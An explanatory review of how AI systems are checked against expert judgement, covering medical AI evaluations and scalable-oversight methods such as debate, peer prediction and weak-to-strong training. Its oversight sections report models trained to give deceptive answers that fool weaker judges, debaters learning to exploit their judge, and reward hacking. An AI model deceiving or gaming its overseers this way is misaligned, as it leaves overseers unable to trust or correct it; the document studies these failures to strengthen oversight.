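| Question type | Questions | Agreement with the reference | Clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one record | 200 | 86.1% | 14 (7.0%) |
| Combine records over time | 179 | 79.5% | 12 (6.7%) |
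| Apply several criteria | 90 | 65.1% | 7 (7.8%) |

Agreement falls by 21 points from the easiest questions to the hardest, but the rate of significant errors hardly changes. The counts are too small to rule out a moderate difference. Even so, a hospital that used the agreement scores to decide where the system was safe would probably trust it too much on simple look-ups. The most common cause of errors on those questions was that the system failed to find the relevant document.

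Moll and colleagues describe the system's error rate (12.2%) as comparable to the rate at which the experts disagreed (13.6%), but add that far more of the system's errors were clinically significant. As they partly acknowledge, the comparison makes the system look better than it is, because when two oncologists disagree, usually only one of them is wrong. The oncologists had twelve clinically significant disagreements among 938 individual answers, which suggests a serious error in about 1.3% of an oncologist's answers, compared with 7.0% of the system's. The oncologists' true rate must be somewhat higher, because two of them can make the same mistake. The system ran on gpt-oss-120b, a model small enough for the hospital's own hardware, and a stronger model might do better.

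The same haematologist helped write the questions, settled the disagreements and classified the system's errors, knowing whose errors they were. A second oncologist independently classified 46 of the 115 and agreed well on their severity (kappa 0.80). The 11 mistakes in the reference were found only because the system disagreed with it, so there may be others that the system shares. Some evidence suggests there aren't many. Two reviewers checked the citations in a sample of 96 answers, and every answer that matched the reference was fully supported by the documents the system retrieved.

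A review panel worked better here than in the urgent-care study because most of the questions were about what the records contained. The haematologist could look up whether a patient had received a drug, whereas the urgent-care panel had to judge whether it was "reasonable" to treat a sore throat without a test.

### Testing both on cases with a known diagnosis

Researchers can also start from patients whom other doctors have already diagnosed. Microsoft tested its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) this way. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) first described the system in a preprint. A peer-reviewed version appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

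The main test uses 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model acting as gatekeeper has the whole case file, including the diagnosis, but gives out only the findings that the doctor or AI system specifically requests. The test also adds up the estimated cost of everything the doctor or AI system orders.

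In MAI-DxO, one language model plays five doctors. The first ranks the three most likely diagnoses, the second chooses tests, and the third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth tracks costs, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency.

凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news article about the *Science* paper, describes a patient who had been falling for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and loose teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve problems, ordered a series of tests and gave a vague combination of causes as its diagnosis. MAI-DxO identified that the patient had once had a gastric bypass and rarely ate fruit. It proposed scurvy and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed the diagnosis, so no panel had to decide which of the two was more convincing. The tests MAI-DxO ordered also give some idea of which features it was using, which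 a final diagnosis alone would not.

The table gives the preprint's scores and the later version's scores as reported in EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, 2025 preprint | 80%, or 85.5% at higher cost | 20% |
| Journal cases, 2026 | 83% | 22% without references, 36% with them |
| Emergency department cases, 2026 | 80% | 47% |

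The restrictions clearly affect the result, since the physicians scored 14 points higher when they could use textbooks and online references. They were also generalists, and each worked alone, whereas a doctor with a patient this puzzling would normally call in specialists. The scores show that MAI-DxO is much better at these cases than a single generalist, but not whether it is better than a hospital team.

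The design of the virtual panel also doesn't explain most of the gap. In the preprint, OpenAI's o3 reached 78.6% accuracy on its own, at an estimated $7,850 per case. With MAI-DxO organising the work, it reached 79.9% for $2,397, so the panel mainly saved money. The physicians spent an average of $2,963.

Nori and colleagues used o3 to score how well each diagnosis matched the published one, on a scale from 1 to 5. An answer counted as correct if it scored at least 4, meaning that the patient's treatment would be largely the same. This is a sensible way to handle answers that differ only in wording. Some clinicians lost credit for such differences in the dermatology study by Liu and colleagues. Physicians at Microsoft also graded 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with o3's grades on five, four of which they thought were too strict. Grading errors at that rate can't explain a gap of 47 points.

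### Limits of a known diagnosis

A published case report omits many results that a doctor might ask for. At first the gatekeeper answered that these were unavailable, but this hinted to players that they were on the wrong track. Nori and colleagues therefore had the gatekeeper invent realistic results consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies found possible problems in eight, and concluded that none gave the diagnosis away.

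Because the gatekeeper has the published diagnosis and makes up results to fit the case, the simulated patient will almost always have the published disease. If the original doctors had made a mistake or overlooked a second illness, a player who suspected this could order the right test and still get a normal result. An AI that improved on the published diagnosis would therefore get no credit. Still, the published diagnosis is probably right in most of these cases, and it is a better standard than a vote among doctors who know less about the patient.

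The selection of cases also matters because journals choose diagnostic puzzles that were hard and that somebody solved. They rarely include patients who had nothing seriously wrong or whose illness was never explained. A system that readily suspects rare diseases could do very well on such cases but order many needless tests in an ordinary clinic. The emergency cases are more typical of everyday practice, and on those MAI-DxO's lead shrinks from 47 points to 33.

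A model may also have read the journal's cases during training. Nori and colleagues held out the 56 most recent cases, many of which were published after the models they tested had been trained. That was a good precaution in 2025, but it is less effective for newer models, whose training data may include those cases.

Real patient records avoid some of these problems. In April 2026, *Science* published a study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that included actual cases from the hospital's emergency department. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors. The team graded diagnoses made at three points between a patient's arrival and admission. This can show when a disagreement is about how to guess from too little information,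 because an AI and a doctor who disagree on arrival may agree an hour later, when the blood tests come back.

Microsoft plans a study at the same hospital in which patients talk to MAI-DxO and researchers compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones, EconoTimes reports. The study will test the system on real patients, but when the two assessments differ, researchers will again be unable to tell which was right without later test results or follow-up.

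### Waiting to see who falls ill

Breast screening is well suited to follow-up because a cancer that everyone missed is often found before the next appointment. Doctors call these interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results of a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists read one group's mammograms with the help of AI, and two radiologists read the other group's without it.

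Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, and the AI group had no more false alarms. Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Follow-up has a big advantage over a review panel because it can reveal errors that the AI and the radiologists share. If both overlook a tumour and the woman is diagnosed a year later, her cancer counts as a miss. Not every interval cancer is a mistake, though, because some grow so fast that nobody could have seen them at the screening. In the knee study, patients' reports of pain were also independent of radiologists' opinions, but such reports are much noisier than a cancer diagnosis.

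Even so, the rise in sensitivity is easy to misread. Sensitivity here is

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

It can rise because screening finds cancers that would otherwise have appeared before the next appointment, or cancers that would not have appeared until much later. We can use the trial's percentages to estimate how much each kind contributed. Suppose the two groups are the same size and the group without AI has 100 interval cancers.

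| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 100 | 88 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Cancers found at screening | 282 | 363 |

With AI, screening found about 81 more cancers, but only 12 fewer appeared between screenings (interval cancers). Most of the other 69 would presumably have been found at the next screening or later, and some might never have caused illness. If the number of interval cancers had not fallen, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%.

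Screening can save a life by finding a cancer a year or two sooner, but it can also find cancers that would never have caused trouble and expose women to treatment they didn't need. Sensitivity doesn't distinguish between the two. The number of interval cancers is a better measure of benefit, but the improvement in that number could be due to chance. The next round of screening should help, because if AI mostly finds cancers earlier, there should be fewer left to find in the AI group.

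The trial also doesn't settle who was right when the AI and a radiologist disagreed, because it compares two ways of organising the work. The AI might have helped by recognising tumours that radiologists don't, or by making them look longer at the right part of the image. Both could produce the same result. The difference may not matter to a health service deciding whether to adopt AI, but only the first would mean that the model had a useful concept that radiologists lacked.

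To learn about the model's concepts, researchers would need to record the AI's and the radiologist's assessments separately for every mammogram, then see which of the women they disagreed about turned out to have cancer. Biopsies would show this for women the radiologist called back. If the AI flagged a woman and the radiologist sent her home, researchers could only wait to see whether she was later diagnosed.

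### Should doctors overrule AI?

Doctors have to decide what to do before they have follow-up results. Whether they should overrule AI became a public dispute in September 2026, when the American Medical Association, which represents US physicians, replied to an article by Emanuel and Khosla in *JAMA*.

The ratings from the urgent-care study give a rough idea of the stakes. We can use them to compare what the physicians did with what would have happened if the clinic had always followed the AI, or if someone had always picked the better of the two.

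| Policy | Optimal | Potentially harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians decide, as they did | 67% | 4.6% |
| Always follow the AI | 77% | 2.8% |
| Always pick the better-rated advice | 86% | 1.8% |

If the ratings are right, always following the AI would have improved decisions, but it would have missed a further gain almost as large, because in nearly 9% of visits the physician's decision was optimal and the AI's advice was not. Doctors can't reach the third row in practice, since nobody knows at the time which advice will get the better rating, so the useful question is how close they can come to it.

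According to the reviewers, physicians often did better because they had information the AI lacked, such as a symptom the patient had mentioned only on the call. A clinic could let doctors overrule the AI freely when they have new information, and ask for a second opinion when they disagree with the AI about the same evidence. But this rule would slow down some good decisions. The most common reason for preferring the physician was that the AI had sent someone to the emergency department unnecessarily, and the physician may have needed no new facts to see that.

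The answer also depends on the system. In the myeloma study, the system's answers contained clinically significant errors about five times as often as the oncologists' answers seem to have, so requiring oncologists to follow it would have made care worse. It makes more sense to set a policy on overruling AI for each system and task, using outcome checks where they exist, because a general policy would have to cover both systems, along with others that nobody has tested against anything except doctors' opinions.

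### The legal risk of disagreeing

Doctors also have to consider the consequences of wrongly overruling the AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Axios, November 2026) covers research on the malpractice risk of departing from an AI's advice.

A legal risk of this kind can lead doctors to make the worse decision. Suppose that, for some type of patient, the AI's advice would harm 30 in 100 and the doctor's own judgement would harm 20. Suppose also that harmed patients win a lawsuit 5% of the time if the doctor followed the AI and 10% of the time if the doctor overruled it. Following the AI then leads to 1.5 successful lawsuits per 100 patients, compared with 2 for overruling it. A doctor who wanted to minimise successful lawsuits would follow the AI, and ten more patients in every 100 would be harmed.

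Hindsight makes this worse, because a case reaches court only when overruling the AI goes badly. Suppose an AI flags 50 of 1,000 mammograms, and five of those 50 show cancer. A radiologist who dismissed flags at random would still be right nine times out of ten. The nine women without cancer have no reason to sue, so a jury hears only about the tenth, whom the AI had correctly flagged. To judge the radiologist fairly, the jury would need to know how often the AI raises false alarms.

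An AI that flags more patients also gives people more occasions to blame doctors. Its developer can make it miss fewer cancers by lowering the threshold for a flag, but this adds false alarms, each of which a doctor has to overrule on the record. If any of the 161 patients whom only the software flagged in the Italian retinopathy study later lost vision, the ophthalmologist's decision would look bad, even though most of those flags may have been wrong.

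A doctor who follows unusual advice from an AI may also have trouble defending that decision in a malpractice case, even if the advice was good. Malpractice law generally compares a doctor's care with what competent colleagues would have done, which is itself a test of agreement with experts. As more doctors use AI, following its advice could become the normal practice against which courts judge other doctors.

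Fear of lawsuits would also spoil some of the evidence about whether the AI or the doctor is right. If doctors go along with the AI to protect themselves, their agreement rate will rise without either becoming more accurate, and researchers will have fewer disagreements to learn from. A clinic could limit the damage by having doctors record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. This would take extra time, and some doctors might object to leaving a record of their wrong first guesses.

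## Experiments in overseeing models stronger than their judges

A clinic can ask doctors to record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, but this helps only if the doctors can reach a diagnosis without the AI. Research on scalable oversight deals with supervisors who can't reliably answer the question themselves. They may still be able to question the model, listen to two models argue, or rule out an answer in their own field. Researchers test these methods on tasks with known answers, and experts supplied many of those answers.

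### Non-experts below the model, experts above it

In 2021, Cotra proposed an experimental design called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than ordinary people but less than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable answers out of the model without help from the experts, who only check the results at the end. If a method keeps passing this check, researchers have some reason to use it on tasks that no expert can check.

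Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People chatted with a language model to answer multiple-choice questions from two collections. MMLU contains exam questions, many on specialised subjects. QuALITY contains questions about stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes for each question, too little time to read the story. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

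| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, with the best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model did better than either did alone. But they saw the correct answer after each question, which a supervisor of a truly stronger model would not see. They were also overconfident. On the exam questions where the group's combined confidence reached its maximum of 99%, the group was right 81% of the time.

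No experts took part in this experiment, because the collections already had answer keys. The full design depends on experts, and when they disagree, someone has to settle on one answer per question. Like the copying model in the earlier example, non-experts who had only learned to predict the panel's answers could then outscore non-experts who were always right.

If the model is better than the experts, no one more skilled is available to check it. As non-experts get better at using the model's abilities, the experts will wrongly mark them down more often. Researchers could instead score the non-experts' answers against real outcomes. For example, non-experts could use a model to read old mammograms, and researchers could compare their answers with later cancer diagnoses.

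### Trusting the model without checking it

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, offer a less encouraging explanation of the MMLU result. Participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. People who got a question right sent the model fewer messages than those who got it wrong (4.5 on average, compared with 5.6), and accuracy was highest when participants didn't consult the model at all. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people probably talk longer about hard questions and also get more of them wrong.

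A rough calculation supports the explanation, though. Suppose people know the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guess among the four options on the rest. To get 57.2% right, they must know about 43% of the answers. If they accept the model's answer to every other question, and it is right 57.2% of the time, their accuracy is

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 0.756

The actual participants scored 75.4%. The model may be less accurate on questions that people find hard, so participants may have done slightly better than they would have by simply deferring to it. But the result gives little reason to think they could tell when the model was wrong. On the stories, the same calculation gives 72%. Participants scored higher, at 76.8%, perhaps because they could ask for a quotation and look for it in the text.

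Deferring in this way stops being oversight once the model knows everything the person knows, because the person then only passes on its answers.

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right, then saw GPT-4's answer and explanation. They knew GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final judgement. Half the participants also received a list of points to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

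GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so neither group did better than someone who always accepted GPT-4's answer. In the preliminary experiment, people who chatted freely with an older model did worse than the model alone (69% against 75%). When they were shown an argument for each answer, they scored 73%, which was not reliably different from the model's score.

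Doing research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers when those answers were wrong. A person who weighs evidence correctly can sometimes be misled, but should on average become less confident in a wrong answer. Participants' written explanations suggest that many took a failure to find anything against the answer as a reason to believe it, although a non-expert with 20 minutes can easily miss the relevant rule of evidence. They may also have been reading the same kinds of web page that GPT-4 had learned from, in which case the support they found for its answer was not independent confirmation.

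The research helped somewhat, because participants moved towards GPT-4's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right. Better guidance might also have helped, since experts thought that only 39% of the suggested points for the 12 wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Recchia and colleagues stress that their results cover only simple methods and mean little for scalable oversight in general. Experts still had to write or check the questions, and without their answers the participants' growing confidence would have looked like progress.

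### Asking specialists what the answer is not

A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such judgements. Each question has *K* possible answers, and each answer belongs to a different specialist's field. Researchers pick one specialist at random and ask whether the correct answer lies in that field. A "yes" identifies the correct answer, and a "no" rules out one wrong answer.

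Suppose the model's accuracy is *A*, and consider only the questions on which a specialist has ruled something out. When the model is right, it never picks the ruled-out answer. When it is wrong, it has picked one of *K* − 1 wrong answers, and the ruled-out answer is equally likely to be any of them. The model therefore picks the ruled-out answer at the rate

*r* = (1 − *A*) / (*K* − 1)

which gives

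*A* = 1 − (*K* − 1)*r*

If there are four options and the model picks the ruled-out one 10% of the time, its accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70%. Yin and colleagues write accuracy as (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2), where *K* is the number of options and *q* is the rate at which the model avoids the ruled-out answer. With *K* at 4 and *q* at 0.9, this also gives 70%.

Multiplying the rate by three multiplies its random error by three as well. With *n* ruled-out answers, the variance of the estimate is 9 × 0.1 × 0.9 / *n*, or 0.81/*n*. With *n* questions whose correct answers are known, it is 0.7 × 0.3 / *n*, or 0.21/*n*. To be equally precise, researchers therefore need about 3.9 times as many ruled-out answers as correct ones. The general formula in the paper gives the same figure:

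1 + (*K* − 2) / *A* = 1 + 2 / 0.7 ≈ 3.9

In practice researchers need fewer specialists than this, because a quarter of them would say "yes" and so supply the correct answer. If researchers combine both kinds of answer in the best way, they need to ask about 2.25 specialists to replace each correct answer. But the number rises steeply with more options and a weaker model. In one of the paper's tests, a model assigns Japanese companies to 16 industries with an accuracy of about 22%, and it takes about 65 ruled-out answers to match one correct answer.

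The derivation assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to be the one ruled out. Choosing the specialist at random ensures this only if all the specialists reply. Suppose a model with 70% accuracy always picks the most tempting wrong answer when it errs. If the specialist for that answer is unsure and declines to reply half the time, that answer will be the one ruled out a fifth of the time instead of a third. The model then picks the ruled-out answer 6% of the time, and the formula gives an accuracy of 82%.

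Specialists also have to be right about their own fields. If each specialist fails to recognise one in ten of the cases in their field, about 3% of the ruled-out answers will be correct. When the specialists' mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the model's estimated accuracy falls from 70% to about 64%. When the specialists and the model make the same mistakes, the estimate can be too high instead, because a specialist who wrongly claims a case confirms the model's wrong answer.

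Yin and colleagues generated the specialists' replies from answer keys, so their experiments confirm the mathematics but do not test how often any of this happens. On questions from US medical licensing exams, for example, the estimate from ruled-out answers was 90.6%, and combining both kinds of answer gave 91.9%, compared with 92.7% for the full answer key. They also used the estimate as a score for automatically improving AI agents, which then did better than hand-designed ones on three benchmarks.

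The method doesn't require any expert to know the whole answer, but it requires the answers to divide neatly between fields. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that fields can overlap and that specialists may be biased or unsure. Even if every specialist were right, the method would fail for a patient with both heart and lung disease, or for an open question such as how to advise someone with chest pain.

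### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two copies of a strong model argue for different answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. Researchers hope that false claims are harder to defend than to refute, so the judge can follow an argument about a problem too hard to solve alone. They often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer.

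In earlier studies, debate helped most when the debaters could see a text that was hidden from the judge. This may show only that debaters are good at finding quotations. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) instead relied on differences in knowledge between debaters and judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as mirror life. The researchers recruited people so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Each person chose between two statements, read one debate and chose again.

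Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. In the experiment that combined several people's votes, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

This is good evidence that debate can correct false beliefs, but weaker evidence that it works better than consultancy. The people who read debates started below chance, so they had more room to improve. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and with groups that small, the nine-point gap between the final scores could easily be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but their own test doesn't rule out chance there either. A judge who is right 57.6% of the time on two-option questions is still a poor supervisor.

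AI judges gained less. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop may be due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not reliably help. When copies of the same model discussed a case, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. On panels of different models, the pattern reversed. Discussion among retina specialists brought out small signs that a vote would have missed, but among near-identical judges it can evidently lead a judge to abandon the right answer.

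Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps an AI judge. A strong model proposed an answer, another copy of that model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was right. The tasks were programming problems and grid puzzles whose solutions a computer can check, so the study needed no experts to set the reference standard. The table shows the change in the judge's macro F1, in percentage points, compared with consultancy.

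| Task | Strong model | Judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Grid puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims without checking them. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairs. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added no measurable benefit.

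Researchers have also begun to train models through debate. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Wells and others in which training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. In another study, by Kenton and others, debate training led to less reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task well) than ordinary training on AI feedback.

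Once debate is in use, the judge must be able to check at least some of the claims, but no expert has to supply the answer. For many medical questions, the judge would probably have to be a doctor.

### Getting two models to agree

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that debate rewards models for being persuasive. In their alternative, two models that disagree look for the crux, the specific claim or step that divides them. Each can keep its answer or adopt the other's. The discussion ends when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model then reads it and gives the final answer.

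The team tested this on 620 very hard multiple-choice questions, keeping only those on which the two models disagreed and exactly one was right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The "Separate advice" column gives the results when the judge reads arguments that each model wrote without seeing the other's.

| Models | Better model alone | Separate advice | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
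|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.4 | 59.3 | 52.2 | 56.5 |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 64.9 | 54.6 | 46.3 | 67.6 |
| Average | 64.6 | 57.0 | 49.2 | 62.1 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points on average, but debate was a very weak baseline here. Since one of the two models was always right, choosing between them by coin toss would score 50%. On average, always following the better model would have worked slightly better than disagreement resolution. For GPT-4o and Claude, the discussion made results noticeably worse, perhaps because GPT-4o changed its mind so readily in both directions.

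The judge also contributed almost nothing. Jiang and colleagues describe the judge, GPT-4o-mini, as a verifier, but it accepted the models' answer in 605 of the 607 cases where they agreed. The models reached agreement at least 96% of the time, so they must have settled on the wrong answer in roughly a third of the cases, outcomes the paper calls agreement traps. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than disagreement resolution, which suggests that a capable judge can learn more from an argument than from an answer the models have already agreed on.

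The method assumes that both models are honestly looking for the truth. Leaving out the questions on which they agreed from the start also leaves out every mistake they shared. A hospital that used two models this way would still need to have experts check a random sample of the agreed answers, as the specialists did in the Thai retinopathy study, or check the sample against outcomes.

### Checking whether the judge found the real mistake

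A judge can correctly reject an answer for a bad reason. Suppose a model recommends the wrong operation because it confused two conditions, and a judge rejects the answer because of a harmless rounding error. If the score depends only on whether the verdict is right, the judge gets full credit, even though the same judge would miss the confusion in an answer with no rounding error.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides data for detecting this. Its five datasets contain worked answers in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and Lojban, and people with relevant expertise have marked or described the mistakes. Researchers can therefore score a judge separately on recognising that an answer is flawed and on finding the flaw. One set of programming examples contains only arguments with a correct conclusion about whether a solution is right but a faulty reason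 for it.

Researchers can also use the data to find out why debate gets worse on harder questions. The judge may find the arguments harder to follow, or the debaters may invent more flaws. An earlier version, *FindTheFlaws* (2025), warns that a debater may recognise the right answer through many small cues that it can't put into words. If another answer is easier to defend, debate rewards the model for giving that one. Similarly, an experienced pathologist who recognises a cancer at a glance might lose an argument about the diagnosis because they can't explain what they saw.

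These datasets rely on experts more than any of the other methods do, and they leave out some of the cases on which experts disagree. In the law, surgery and Lojban sets, a sentence counts only if a majority of the annotators gave it the same label. The experts also had to confirm that each question was clear, which reduced one medical set from 319 examples to 222. In that set, when several annotators described a mistake, the scoring used only the main annotator's description.

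This makes the scores cleaner, but a judge gets no credit for finding a real mistake that the expert overlooked. If the judge is a model that knows more than the annotators, such cases could become common, and an independent expert would have to review the mismatches to find them.

### Rewarding answers that help to predict other answers

Peer prediction needs no reference answer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses it to score language models. In a presentation of the work, Qiu and colleagues explain the idea with a question from a 1982 US college entrance exam. A small circle rolls around a circle three times as wide, and the student is asked how many times it turns. Most people say three. The correct answer is four, and even the person who set the question got it wrong. Someone who knows why the answer is four can guess that most other people will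 say three, but those who say three have no reason to expect anyone to say four. Better-informed people can therefore predict the answers of less-informed people, even when nobody marking the test knows the correct one.

To score an answer, a separate model (the predictor) estimates how likely another participant is to give the answer that the participant in fact gave. It does this once without seeing the answer being scored and once after reading it. The score is

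log P(other answer | scored answer) − log P(other answer)

If reading the scored answer raises the predictor's estimate from 50% to 80%, the score is log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If the estimate instead falls to 30%, the score is −0.51. Each participant's total is the sum of their scores over all the other participants.

The predictor can be very weak. Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers that scored well on peer prediction, using a predictor with only 135 million parameters, and it regained most of the lost accuracy. When small models judged answers directly, deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size could fool them, and the judges did worse than random guessing. Peer prediction still worked when the difference in size was more than 100 times.

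The mathematical guarantee assumes that everyone starts from the same beliefs about how answers relate to one another. Qiu and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds approximately when those beliefs differ, if the group is large and varied. The results seem to depend on the subject. The correlation between peer-prediction scores and accuracy was 0.82 in biology and 0.80 in mathematics, but only 0.02 in the humanities. It may also be low for questions like those that divided the three psychiatrists.

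Shared errors are a more serious problem. In the earlier example with misleading cases, each expert agrees with the always-right model on 80% of cases, with another expert on 82.2% and with the misled model on 90%. Suppose that yes and no are equally common and the predictor knows these rates but sees only the bare answers. The always-right model's average score is

0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) = 0.19

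The experts, the only participants who are always right, score lowest at 0.22, while the misled model scores 0.37. A full explanation could help, because it might mention the tempting mistake and let the predictor foresee it. But the predictor must be able to use the explanation, which is harder for a very weak predictor.

Qiu and colleagues found a similar weakness when participants lied. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once two participants were deceptive. A much smaller predictor was more resistant to deception, though its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

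Scoring needs no answers from experts, but choosing the predictor requires some known answers. In one comparison, scores from a predictor with half a billion parameters correlated positively with correctness (0.19), while scores from one with 7 billion correlated negatively (−0.16). Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several predictors on a small set of tasks with known answers. If the experts who supply those answers share a mistake, the choice of predictor may favour that mistake.

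### Training a strong model on a weak one's answers

Weak-to-strong training relies on the strong model to learn something better than the answers it receives, rather than trying to improve the supervisor's judgement. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) describes the usual experiment. A weak supervisor learns from correct answers and then labels new examples, and a strong student learns from those labels. For comparison, researchers train another copy of the strong model directly on correct answers. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the student 80% and the comparison model 90%, the student has closed half the gap between the supervisor and the comparison model.

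Burns and colleagues showed in 2023 that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can outperform the weaker model. According to *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), this works even when the strong model's internal representations stay fixed and only a simple classifier on top of them learns from the labels. The strong model must therefore already have had the relevant concepts, and the weak labels only had to identify them.

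The kind of mistakes the supervisor makes matters as much as the number. As with experts' labels, random mistakes tend to average out in training, but the student will learn a consistent one, such as always mistaking a particular harmless growth for cancer. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (November 2026) therefore proposes choosing supervisors by what the student learns from them.

Other recent work tries to remove bad labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) estimates when to trust the weak supervisor, and *DC-W2S* (2026) selects the more reliable labels for training models that check biological reasoning. Both probably work best on scattered mistakes, because a supervisor that is always wrong about the same kind of growth may look as reliable on those cases as on the ones it gets right.

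Training the supervisor still requires correct answers, which in medicine usually come from experts, and the comparison model needs them too. If nobody has correct answers for a task, a student that departs from its supervisor's labels may have found either the right rule or a shortcut, and its agreement with the supervisor is equally low in both cases.
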